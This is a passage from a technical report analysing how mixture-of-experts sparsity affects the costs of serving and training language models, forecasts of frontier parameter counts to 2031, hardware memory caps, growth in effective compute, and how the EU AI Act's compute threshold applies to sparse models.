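Epoch estimates that a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds to read the KV cache. Reading all the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds, which all the requests in the batch share. Arithmetic and reading can happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

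A small batch doesn't need all the weights. If K2.6 has the same expert layout as Kimi K2 (8 of 384 per token) and the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of $B$ requests uses on average this share of the experts in each layer:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{384}\right)^{B}$$

That is 19% for 10 requests and 88% for 100. The table extends Epoch's numbers to small batches and to two hypothetical dense models with the same attention and KV cache as K2.6. The last three columns show rack time per request in milliseconds.

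| Requests in the batch | Weights K2.6 reads per step | Dense, 32 billion | Kimi K2.6 | Dense, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 28 | 29 | 870 |
| 10 | 100 GB | 3.3 | 18 | 87 |
| 100 | 440 GB | 1.5 | 8 | 26 |
| 870 | 500 GB | 1.5 | 1.5 | 26 |

With a single request, K2.6 costs about the same to serve as a dense model of its active size, because it reads only the experts that request uses. With 10 or 100 requests at once, it costs more than five times as much, because the requests share few experts. At about 870 requests, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and the two models cost the same again. The small dense model reaches its lowest cost at about 28 requests, so K2.6 needs roughly 30 times as many simultaneous users to match that cost. K2.6 is cheaper than the large dense model at any number of requests.

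Real racks are slower than this. Epoch fitted its estimates to 111 test runs of the nearly identical Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak reading speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Slow reading and fixed delays both make large batches more important. A sparse model needs a smaller batch when inputs are long. With 25,000 tokens of input, attention takes much more arithmetic, and the crossover falls from about 870 requests to 130. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, also lowers the crossover.

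Idle parameters also take up memory that the KV cache could use. This hardly matters for K2.6, whose weights fill only 4% of the rack's memory. A model of 20 trillion parameters would fill three quarters of it, leaving room for fewer requests, so the work of reading the weights would be split among fewer of them.

### Comparing an MoE model with dense ones

In a comparison from the end of 2024, Epoch AI found that an MoE model is cheaper to serve than a dense model with the same total size but more expensive than one with the same active size. Its cost within that range depends on how fast the developer wants it to run. In prefill, or in slow decoding with large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so the model gets the full saving from its idle parameters. Fast decoding requires spreading the work over more chips, which adds communication between them, and the developer has to use smaller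 batches to keep that communication short. On an H100 chip, reading weights takes longer than arithmetic at batches below about 300 tokens, so the low number of active parameters no longer helps.

Sparse models still have some advantages over dense ones of the same total size. They tend to have fewer layers, so a token makes fewer trips between chips, and each trip often carries less data. Epoch gives the example of GPT-4, which is rumored to have 1.8 trillion total parameters and 16 experts, two of which run per token. A dense model of the same depth and total size would be four times as wide. GPT-4 sends each token's vector, which is a quarter as wide, to two experts, so it moves about half as much data.

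Epoch expressed each of GPT-4's costs as the size of a dense model with the same cost:

| Cost | Equivalent dense size |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
| Reading weights | 1.8 trillion |
| Number of layers | 400 billion |
| Data sent between chips | 635 billion |

For fast decoding of short texts, Epoch ignored arithmetic and took a weighted geometric mean of the other three, with half the weight on reading:

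$$1800^{0.5} \times 400^{0.25} \times 635^{0.25} \approx 950$$

GPT-4 would then cost about as much to serve as a dense model with 950 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, a model with a sparsity ratio of 8 costs as much to serve as a dense model half its total size, and a model with a ratio of 4 costs as much as a dense model 65% of its size. The weights in the mean are a matter of judgment, and the rule applies only to fast decoding of short texts. With long texts, attention accounts for most of the cost, and the way a model stores its KV cache matters more than its parameter count.

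Forecasters often use a closed model's speed and price to guess its size. Epoch's comparison suggests that high speed is better evidence of a model's total parameter count than of its active count. But as the K2.6 example shows, a large rack with enough users can make a sparse model nearly as cheap to serve as a dense model of its active size, so a low price could mean either a small model or a large sparse one with many users.

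### The shrinking and regrowth of frontier models

Erdil (2024) used evidence of this kind in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Erdil thought the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, the leading models had become several times smaller than GPT-4, after model size grew more than 10,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

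Erdil attributed the change mostly to serving costs. After ChatGPT, demand grew so quickly that developers chose smaller models and trained them on more text. They also trained small models to imitate larger ones. Models that write long chains of reasoning made fast, cheap decoding more valuable. The switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's also led to smaller models, but this was a one-time effect. Synthetic data gave developers another way to spend compute without making the model bigger.

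Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this forecast directly because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of their models. The largest documented models grew again, though somewhat later than Erdil expected. In 2025, Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters, fewer than GPT-4's rumored 1.8 trillion. In 2026, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3 passed that figure with 2.4 and 2.8 trillion, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion.

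The evidence about closed models is weaker. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI keeps half the price as margin and that Moonshot sells near cost, and guessed that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6. That would put it above 1 trillion parameters but not necessarily above 1.8 trillion.

The consultancy Omdia estimates much slower growth, with frontier models growing by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports (2026). That compounds to 28% over five years, close to the growth from GLaM to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Omdia's figure is compatible with the reversal, because sizes could have dipped in 2024 and then recovered, but it suggests that much of the recent growth has been a return to earlier sizes.

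Erdil also gave a 60% probability that frontier models would grow by less than a factor of 10 in the three years after the next generation's release. That period runs into 2028, so the forecast is still open. If the 2025 generation was about as large as GPT-4, a tenfold increase would mean around 18 trillion parameters.

### A projection to 1.4 quadrillion parameters

One forecaster projected in 2026 that models would grow far beyond that, to 10 trillion total parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. In this projection, training compute determines the number of active parameters, while the memory of the serving hardware and a minimum output speed limit the total number.

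The speed target is 80 tokens a second for each user. The forecaster assumes that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass through the model, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass. If the model is too big for one scale-up system, such as a rack, several systems can each hold some of the layers, and a request goes through them in turn.

Suppose half of the memory holds weights and half holds KV cache, and let $t$ be the time a system needs to read its whole memory. At each of $n$ systems, the request waits $t/2$ for the weights. Only one group of requests in $n$ is at a given system at any moment, so reading the KV cache takes $t/(2n)$ per system, or $t/2$ along the whole chain. The speed target therefore requires

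$$\frac{nt}{2} + \frac{t}{2} \le 37.5\ \text{milliseconds}$$

A GB200 rack has a $t$ of 24 milliseconds, which allows two racks. At half a byte per parameter, half of the memory in two racks of 13.8 TB holds about 27 trillion parameters. The same calculation gives a cap for each generation of hardware:

| Scale-up system | Year in wide use | Memory | Time to read it | Systems in chain | Cap on total parameters |
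|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra, larger "Kyber" rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| Feynman, eight linked Kyber racks | 2029 | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1.7 quadrillion |
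| Feynman, second year | 2030 | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2.9 quadrillion |

More memory per chip can lower the cap on model size if reading speed doesn't rise with it. GB300 holds more than GB200 but takes longer to read, so only one rack can be used within the speed target. Rubin raises the cap again because its memory is faster to read. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same 288 GB per chip as GB300 and a reading speed of 19.2 TB a second, slightly slower than the forecaster assumed. Reading the whole memory then takes 15 milliseconds, which still allows four racks but leaves no time to spare.

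The forecaster estimated active size with the compute rule, using the ratios of 120 and 240 training tokens per active parameter described earlier, at sparsity ratios of 8 and 30. From 2027 on, these ratios require more than the assumed 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, of which perhaps half is text. The projection therefore handles the shortfall partly by repeating data and partly by enlarging the active model.

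| Year | Pretraining compute | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Total parameters | Serving cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 0.53 trillion | 8 | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ | 3.8 trillion | 8 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
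| 2029 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | 22 trillion | 30 | 650 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2031 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 48 trillion | 30 | 1.4 quadrillion | 1.7–2.9 quadrillion |

In 2024, the best model for the available compute would have been three to four times too big for the servers of the time. This adds a hardware reason to Erdil's explanation for why models shrank. From 2025 on, the projected models fit on the available servers, and by 2028 training compute is the tighter limit. Serving capacity still limits how sparse a model can be. In 2027, a model with a sparsity ratio of 30 would need 96 trillion parameters, more than the 83 trillion that four Rubin racks can serve.

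Total size grows 24-fold from 2026 to 2028, while training compute grows 15-fold. Under the general growth rule, the extra compute alone would raise active size 3.9-fold. The higher token ratio reduces this to 2.8-fold, and the shortage of data raises it to about 6-fold. The sparsity ratio also rises 3.75-fold. Without the data shortage, total size would grow only about 11-fold, less than compute.

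From 2028 to 2031 the sparsity ratio stays at 30, and compute starts to grow faster than total size. Compute grows 11-fold and total size about 6-fold, even though the worsening shortage keeps pushing developers toward larger active models. Total size therefore outpaces compute only while sparsity is rising. Over the whole five years, total size grows 140-fold and compute about 170-fold.

### Rumors and assumptions in the projection

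Few of the inputs are documented. The compute estimate for 2023 starts from rumors about how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-4. Later estimates depend on SemiAnalysis's claims and estimates of how much computing power the leading companies will have, including 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027. The forecaster then guesses what share goes to one training run. No developer has publicly reported a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The forecaster thinks this figure probably matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed that model's size or training compute.

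The speed and power of Feynman chips are guesses too, since NVIDIA hasn't released full specifications. NVIDIA has announced the Kyber racks, but one commenter on the projection pointed to reports that they will be late. Without them, the 240-trillion-parameter model projected for 2028 would be almost three times as large as a chain of Rubin racks could serve at the target speed.

The training estimates also assume 40% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's own benchmark for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips reached only about 21% of the 8-bit peak. Halving utilization would halve the compute and reduce the 2028 model from 240 to about 140 trillion parameters. The token ratios are even less certain, because the experiments behind them used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 2026 run.

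The assumed speed target also affects the cap, and it may be too strict. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the least that users accept, and its spot checks found GPT-5.5 running at 30–35 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40–45. At 35 tokens a second, a pass could take 86 milliseconds instead of 37.5. Six GB200 racks could then form a chain, which would raise the cap from 27 to 83 trillion parameters on the same hardware.

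### Is a sparsity ratio of 8 or 30 realistic?

The 24-fold growth from 2026 to 2028 depends heavily on the low ratio of 8 assumed for 2026. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max already have ratios of 27 and 34. If the 2026 frontier model had a ratio of 27, the same compute would give it about 1 trillion active and 26 trillion total parameters, just within the cap for two GB200 racks. Growth to 240 trillion in 2028 would then be about 9-fold, well below the 15-fold growth in compute. Keeping the ratio at 8 through 2028 would also reduce growth, giving about 75 trillion parameters in that year.

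The forecaster thinks Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they have less training compute and can't afford to serve models with many active parameters. They fill a server's memory with idle parameters because that is the cheapest way to improve the model. A company with more compute would do better with more active parameters at the same total size, which also requires less training text. This fits the earlier experiments at fixed total size, in which the best ratio fell as the budget grew. But this explanation applies only if memory is scarce, and the projected 2026 model uses half or less of the memory it could.

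Other objections concern the higher ratio. The forecaster inferred from small experiments that more sparsity keeps helping as long as there is enough text. A commenter replied that this must be true in the limit, because a model with unlimited data could be a giant table of answers, so we can learn little from it about real networks. Another argued that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, which would make the active models smaller. This commenter also objected at first to the low ratios assumed for the largest models, but later found them more plausible for developers with very little text to spare.

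Reasoning ability may be a bigger problem. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments on small models, mathematics results peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. The projected 2028 model would train on about 420 trillion tokens including repeats, or 1.8 per total parameter, and the 2031 model on about 0.5 per total parameter. If the same ratio is best for models this large, a developer with this much compute would be better off with far fewer idle parameters.

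Price is also uncertain. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters would cost $3,000 per million output tokens and run at 10–20 tokens a second. At that price, Erdil expected most customers to get better results from a smaller model that reasons for longer. The forecaster estimates only $165 per million output tokens for the 240-trillion-parameter model. This estimate takes Mythos 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, multiplies it by six for the increase in active parameters, divides by 1.8 because arithmetic is cheaper on Rubin chips, and multiplies by five because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

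Most of the difference comes from the hardware. Erdil's model would have to run on many small servers, while the forecaster's would run on racks that hold it with room to spare and would have enough users to fill large batches. In the forecaster's case, serving cost depends mostly on active size and the KV cache, as in the example of K2.6. The forecaster concludes that developers will have little reason to keep total size far below the cap.

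### What could loosen the cap

The projected caps already assume four bits per parameter, and would be half as large at eight bits. NVIDIA reports that its 4-bit format shrinks a model by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 8 bits, rather than 2, because every 16 values share an 8-bit scaling factor. The scaling factors bring storage to 4.5 bits per parameter, which lowers the caps by about a ninth. Raising the caps further through lower precision would mean using fewer than four bits, where each reduction risks a greater loss of accuracy.

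Expert parallelism helps in serving as well as in training. Spreading a layer's experts over more chips means each chip holds fewer of them, which leaves more memory for the KV cache and lets each expert process tokens from more requests at a time. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking runs ten times as fast on a GB200 rack as on the older H200 servers. The GB200 rack uses different chips and also links more of them together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of linking more chips.

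Spreading experts over several racks would remove the cap in its present form, and DeepSeek-V3's design already allows experts to be on different servers, but communication between racks adds delay. A token makes two trips per layer, or 200 trips on each pass through a 100-layer model. If each trip between racks added 0.1 milliseconds, the trips would take up 20 of the 37.5 milliseconds available. The forecaster doubts that developers would accept slower output or higher cost in exchange for more idle parameters.

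#### Lookup memories

Another way around the cap is to store some parameters outside the chips' fast memory. Ordinary experts are badly suited to this because the router picks them based on the previous layer's output, so the system can't know in advance which ones to fetch. A large batch also uses nearly all of them at every step.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces a module called Engram that avoids both problems. Engram takes the last few tokens of the text, converts them into row numbers with a fixed formula, and reads those rows from a very large table. The model compares the result with its representation of the context and gives the result less weight if the two don't fit. Each token uses only a few rows, whatever the size of the table. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the server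 can fetch the rows from the main processor's cheaper memory while the chips are still working on earlier layers. In a test, a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how to divide a fixed number of idle parameters between experts and the table, using models with a sparsity ratio of 10 and compute budgets of $2 \times 10^{20}$ and $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the idle parameters in the table. At the larger budget, the loss fell from 1.725 to 1.711, roughly the improvement that the Chinchilla curve predicts from 15% more compute. When the table held more than about 60% of the idle parameters, the model was worse than one with experts alone, because the harm from having less computation outweighed the benefit of more memory.

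Their larger test compared two models, each with 27 billion parameters and the same amount of arithmetic per token. The one with a lookup table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. It isn't obvious why a lookup table would help with reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers no longer have to work out fixed facts, such as which entity a name refers to, so more of the network is free for harder steps.

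At the best split, moving a quarter of the idle parameters to cheaper memory would raise the cap by only about a third. The gain could be larger if developers added a table on top of a full set of experts. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a model with 3 billion, and the loss fell steadily as the table grew. Such tables would have plenty of room, since NVIDIA's Vera processor has up to 1.5 TB of memory, about five times as much as one Rubin chip. Nobody has shown that the trend continues to tables of many trillions of parameters. If it does, total parameter counts could rise quickly with almost no change in training compute, which would make them an even poorer guide to that compute.

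### Growth in total serving capacity

The cap applies to a single model. The number of users developers can serve depends on all their hardware, and that total capacity has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li of Epoch estimates that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Memory and communication matter most for agents, which work with long texts and write many tokens.

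A forecast that used growth in FLOP per second would have underestimated this growth by almost half. But the 4.6 does not measure growth in the size of model that developers can serve. From GB300 to Rubin, NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on an agent benchmark, at a demanding speed of 160 tokens a second per user. Memory per chip stayed at 288 GB. Faster memory reads and better software let the same memory serve more requests, but they do not make room for more parameters.

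Growing demand may use up the new capacity before developers can use it for larger models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, though its proxies don't measure the size of the models meeting that demand. If supply falls behind, Epoch expects developers to reserve their largest models for valuable work such as programming and give everyday users smaller ones.

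Fast memory is also the scarce part of the hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat it as the bottleneck in producing AI chips. Elmeleegy (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *More Performance From Every Byte*, expects tight supply and rising prices in the near term. At four bits per parameter, one copy of a 240-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of more than 400 Rubin chips, and serving requests would take more. A developer short of chips may therefore stay well below the cap, even if the extra parameters add almost no arithmetic.

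## Recalculating forecasts of cost and pace

The cost of a training run depends on how much chip time it takes and what that time costs:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}} \times \text{price of chip time}$$

For a given loss, sparsity lowers the training compute, $C$, but usually lowers utilization too.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A sparse model with a compute multiplier of 6 would need a sixth of that compute to match the loss of a dense model trained with the full amount. The table assumes that the sparse model runs at 54% of the dense model's utilization, as Marin's earlier MoE recipe did, and that both use H100 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second.

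| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $8.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Utilization | 40% | 21.6% |
| Chip-hours | 347 million | 107 million |
| Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | $690 million | $210 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 145,000 | 45,000 |
| Purchase price of those chips | $3.5–6.9 billion | $1.1–2.1 billion |

The sparse model costs about 3.2 times less ($6 \times 0.54$). The last row takes its price per H100, $24,000–48,000 including servers and networking, from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Funding forecasts usually count the purchase price, which is five to ten times the rental cost here because the owner can use the chips for years afterward.

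A developer can also keep the original budget and train a better model. For $690 million, a sparse run can use $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and multiplying by 6 gives an effective compute of $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Keeping the budget is probably closer to what the leading companies do, since their training costs keep rising.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Training costs grow 3.5x a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. These figures are consistent, because 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. If utilization fell by 10% a year as models became sparser, costs would grow about 3.7x a year for the same growth in compute.

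The price of chip time doesn't always follow the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year by May, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Utilization is a bigger source of error. Epoch's model of future training runs uses a range of 20% to 60%, which can change the cost by a factor of three, about as much as the whole saving from sparsity in the table.

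### Years gained from a multiplier

If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a one-time gain of $m$ brings every later level forward by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The forecaster who projected growth to 1.4 quadrillion parameters estimated that the peak performance of frontier training systems was growing 3.55x a year. GPT-4's system had about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, with a combined peak of $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI planned to use in 2026 would have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips and a peak of about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second, roughly 160 times that of GPT-4's system four years earlier.

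This rate is lower than Epoch's 5x because it leaves out the length of the run. Epoch found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and $3.55 \times 1.4$ is almost exactly 5. Epoch also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and developers will reach this limit around 2027. After that, 3.55x may be the better forecast even if companies keep adding chips at the same pace.

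The table shows the years gained at both rates and at 1.4x a year, the rate the forecaster expects if spending on training systems stops growing.

| One-time gain | 5x a year | 3.55x a year | 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sparsity ratio from 8 to 30) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| 3.2 (the saving in chip time above) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| 6 (dense to a ratio of 30, at equal utilization) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

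At 3.55x a year, doubling the multiplier is worth about six and a half months. Growth then continues at the old rate.

A multiplier that rises with compute does change the rate. Take the faster of the two growth rates that Tian and colleagues' formula gives, 1.26x for each tenfold increase in compute. Yearly growth in effective compute becomes

$$3.55 \times 1.26^{\log_{10} 3.55} = 3.55 \times 1.136 \approx 4.0$$

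This effect adds up to a doubling only after training compute grows a thousandfold, which takes five and a half years. Over a shorter period, a one-time switch to sparser models matters more.

If the sparsity ratio has stopped rising and the multiplier doesn't grow with scale, effective compute grows 3.55x a year, the same rate as training compute.

Falling utilization can cancel part of any of these gains. Suppose that going from a ratio of 8 to 30 doubles the multiplier but lowers utilization from 40% to 30%. The net gain is then 1.5x, which is worth 0.32 years instead of 0.55. For the rising multiplier, growth drops from 4.0x to 3.8x if utilization falls 5% a year, and the benefit disappears if it falls about 11% a year.

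| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier (saturated ratio) | 3.55x | 5.5 |
| Multiplier doubles once, at the start | 3.55x | 4.9 |
| Multiplier grows 1.26x per tenfold compute | 4.0x | 5.0 |
| The same, with utilization falling 5% a year | 3.8x | 5.2 |

Using Epoch's 5x instead of 3.55x would cut the first row to 4.3 years, a larger change than any of these differences.

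### The forecast for 2026 to 2028

The forecaster estimates that the projected 15-fold growth in pretraining compute from 2026 to 2028 amounts to 30-fold growth in effective compute, because raising the sparsity ratio from 8 to 30 doubles the multiplier from 3 to 6. Developers have enough text for the 2026 model, but the 2028 model would need about 4.5 times as much as they will have. The forecaster guesses that this shortage reduces the growth in effective compute to perhaps 20-fold.

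That is 3.9x per year from compute alone, 5.5x with sparsity and 4.5x after adjusting for the data shortage. This last adjustment is a judgment rather than a calculation. The forecaster expects the 2028 model to be ahead of the 2026 one by about as much as Claude Mythos 5 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1.

If the leading closed models of 2026 already have ratios near Kimi K3's 27 instead of 8, raising them to 30 adds only about 5%, which increases the 15x to 16x before any loss from the data shortage.

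From 2028 to 2031, sparsity adds nothing further because the ratio stays at 30. The data shortfall widens to a factor of 15, and the improvement is maybe two thirds as large on a logarithmic scale as in the previous period. That is about 7x in three years, or 1.9x a year. Much of the slowdown comes from compute, which grows only 2.2x a year.

### Limits on money and construction

The forecaster's longer projection is about funding. A training system with 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene system was expected to cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep growing 2.35x a year, they will reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The forecaster considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI becomes far more useful by then. Epoch's 2025 projections for the largest training cluster in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, with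 $200 billion in the median scenario.

Once spending stops growing, compute grows only because hardware gets cheaper, at about 1.4x a year. On this path, training systems grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years. In the discussion of the forecast, one commenter argued that rising chip production and shrinking profit margins would support about 1.55x a year, and the forecaster agreed that 2045 was a reasonable date for the second 2,000-fold increase. Another commenter thought that even 1.4x might be too high, because better chips have required ever more spending on research.

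If compute growth slowed to 1.4x a year, doubling the multiplier from sparsity would be worth about two years of growth instead of half a year. A multiplier that rises with scale would do much less. If it grew 1.26x with each tenfold increase in compute, it would raise the annual growth of effective compute from 1.4x to only 1.45x.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect slower growth, which is that bigger projects take longer to build. The estimates rise with the size of a company's investment:

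| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

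Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models bring in, and then decide on the next one. If each tenfold step adds about a year of lead time, the wait between decisions grows. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch estimates 2035 after accounting for lengthening lead times.

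That delay implies that spending grows by an average of about 1.5x a year. With chips improving at 1.49x a year, compute would grow about 2.3x a year, and doubling the multiplier would equal ten months of that growth. Changing a model's architecture also doesn't require a new building, so a developer waiting for chips has more reason to look for such gains.

Epoch lists several reasons the delay could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so single training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if they used a larger share of it.

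That share is limited because training and serving need the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a training run that would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch researcher You called this "pretty irresponsible" and thought it unrealistic to expect a model a hundred times larger every two years, since capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. At 3.55x a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years, or 3.1 years if doubling the multiplier counts toward the increase.

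So far spending hasn't slowed to the pace in Epoch's argument. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3x. But the two companies can't keep outgrowing the whole industry for long. They used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of that total within five years. For them to keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

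### Counting sparsity twice

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or 2.8x a year. Combined with 3.55x growth in training compute, this gives 10x annual growth in effective compute. Adding a separate factor for sparsity would probably count its gains twice.

Extrapolating the trend already counts the gain from sparsity, because it assumes that new inventions will keep arriving at the old rate, and sparsity is one of the inventions that kept the trend going. This holds even though the data behind that estimate end in 2023, when most language models with published details were dense, and so contain little of sparsity's benefit. From 2023 to 2026 the trend implies a 23-fold gain. If the switch from dense models to a ratio of about 30 supplied a factor of 6, everything else has to supply only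 a factor of 3.8, or 1.6x a year, to match the trend. Multiplying the 23 by the 6 would make forecast milestones arrive about nine months too early if growth is 10x a year.

A forecaster can avoid this by using the overall trend alone, or by adding up the contributions of separate inventions, including sparsity. The second method is harder, but it shows what happens when sparsity stops rising. Under the square-root rule, going from Mixtral's ratio in 2023 to Kimi K3's in 2026 raised the multiplier by about 1.4x a year. If that contribution ended and nothing new replaced it, growth of 2.8x a year would fall to 2.0x. The uncertainty in the overall trend is at least as large as that drop, since Epoch cites estimates from 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

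The forecasts in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, don't have a separate term for sparsity. One of its methods extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, a trend that already reflects sparse models. The group's later AI Futures Model multiplies training compute by a single measure of software efficiency. Neither approach counts sparsity twice unless someone adds a factor for it. Both could still overestimate the pace of progress if sparsity drove much of the recent gains and can add little more.

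A forecast can also count utilization twice. Epoch's 5x a year is the growth in the arithmetic that training runs required, so it already reflects whatever utilization developers achieved. A forecaster who starts from this figure shouldn't lower it to account for sparse models using chips less efficiently. That correction belongs in forecasts that start from chips or dollars, such as the one based on 3.55x.

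### Which models pass a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need more oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Providers can contest this by showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Otherwise they must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

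For sparse models, the result depends on how the provider counts. The Commission's guidelines give the formula $6PD$, with $P$ as the total number of parameters, but only for some dense language models. For DeepSeek-V3, this formula would give six times the threshold, although the true figure is about a third of the threshold. The guidelines' general method, which multiplies the operations in one full pass by the number of passes, works for sparse models too.

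Providers may instead calculate compute from the number of chips, training time, peak chip speed and utilization. Two examples in the guidelines assume 50% utilization. An outsider who assumed the same for a run like Marin's, which had 21.5% utilization, would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.3.

Sparsity also changes what a model at the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the active-parameter rule, just under the threshold, although counting attention and later training stages could well put the total over it. By the square-root rule, its effective compute is about $5.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than that of the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the threshold.

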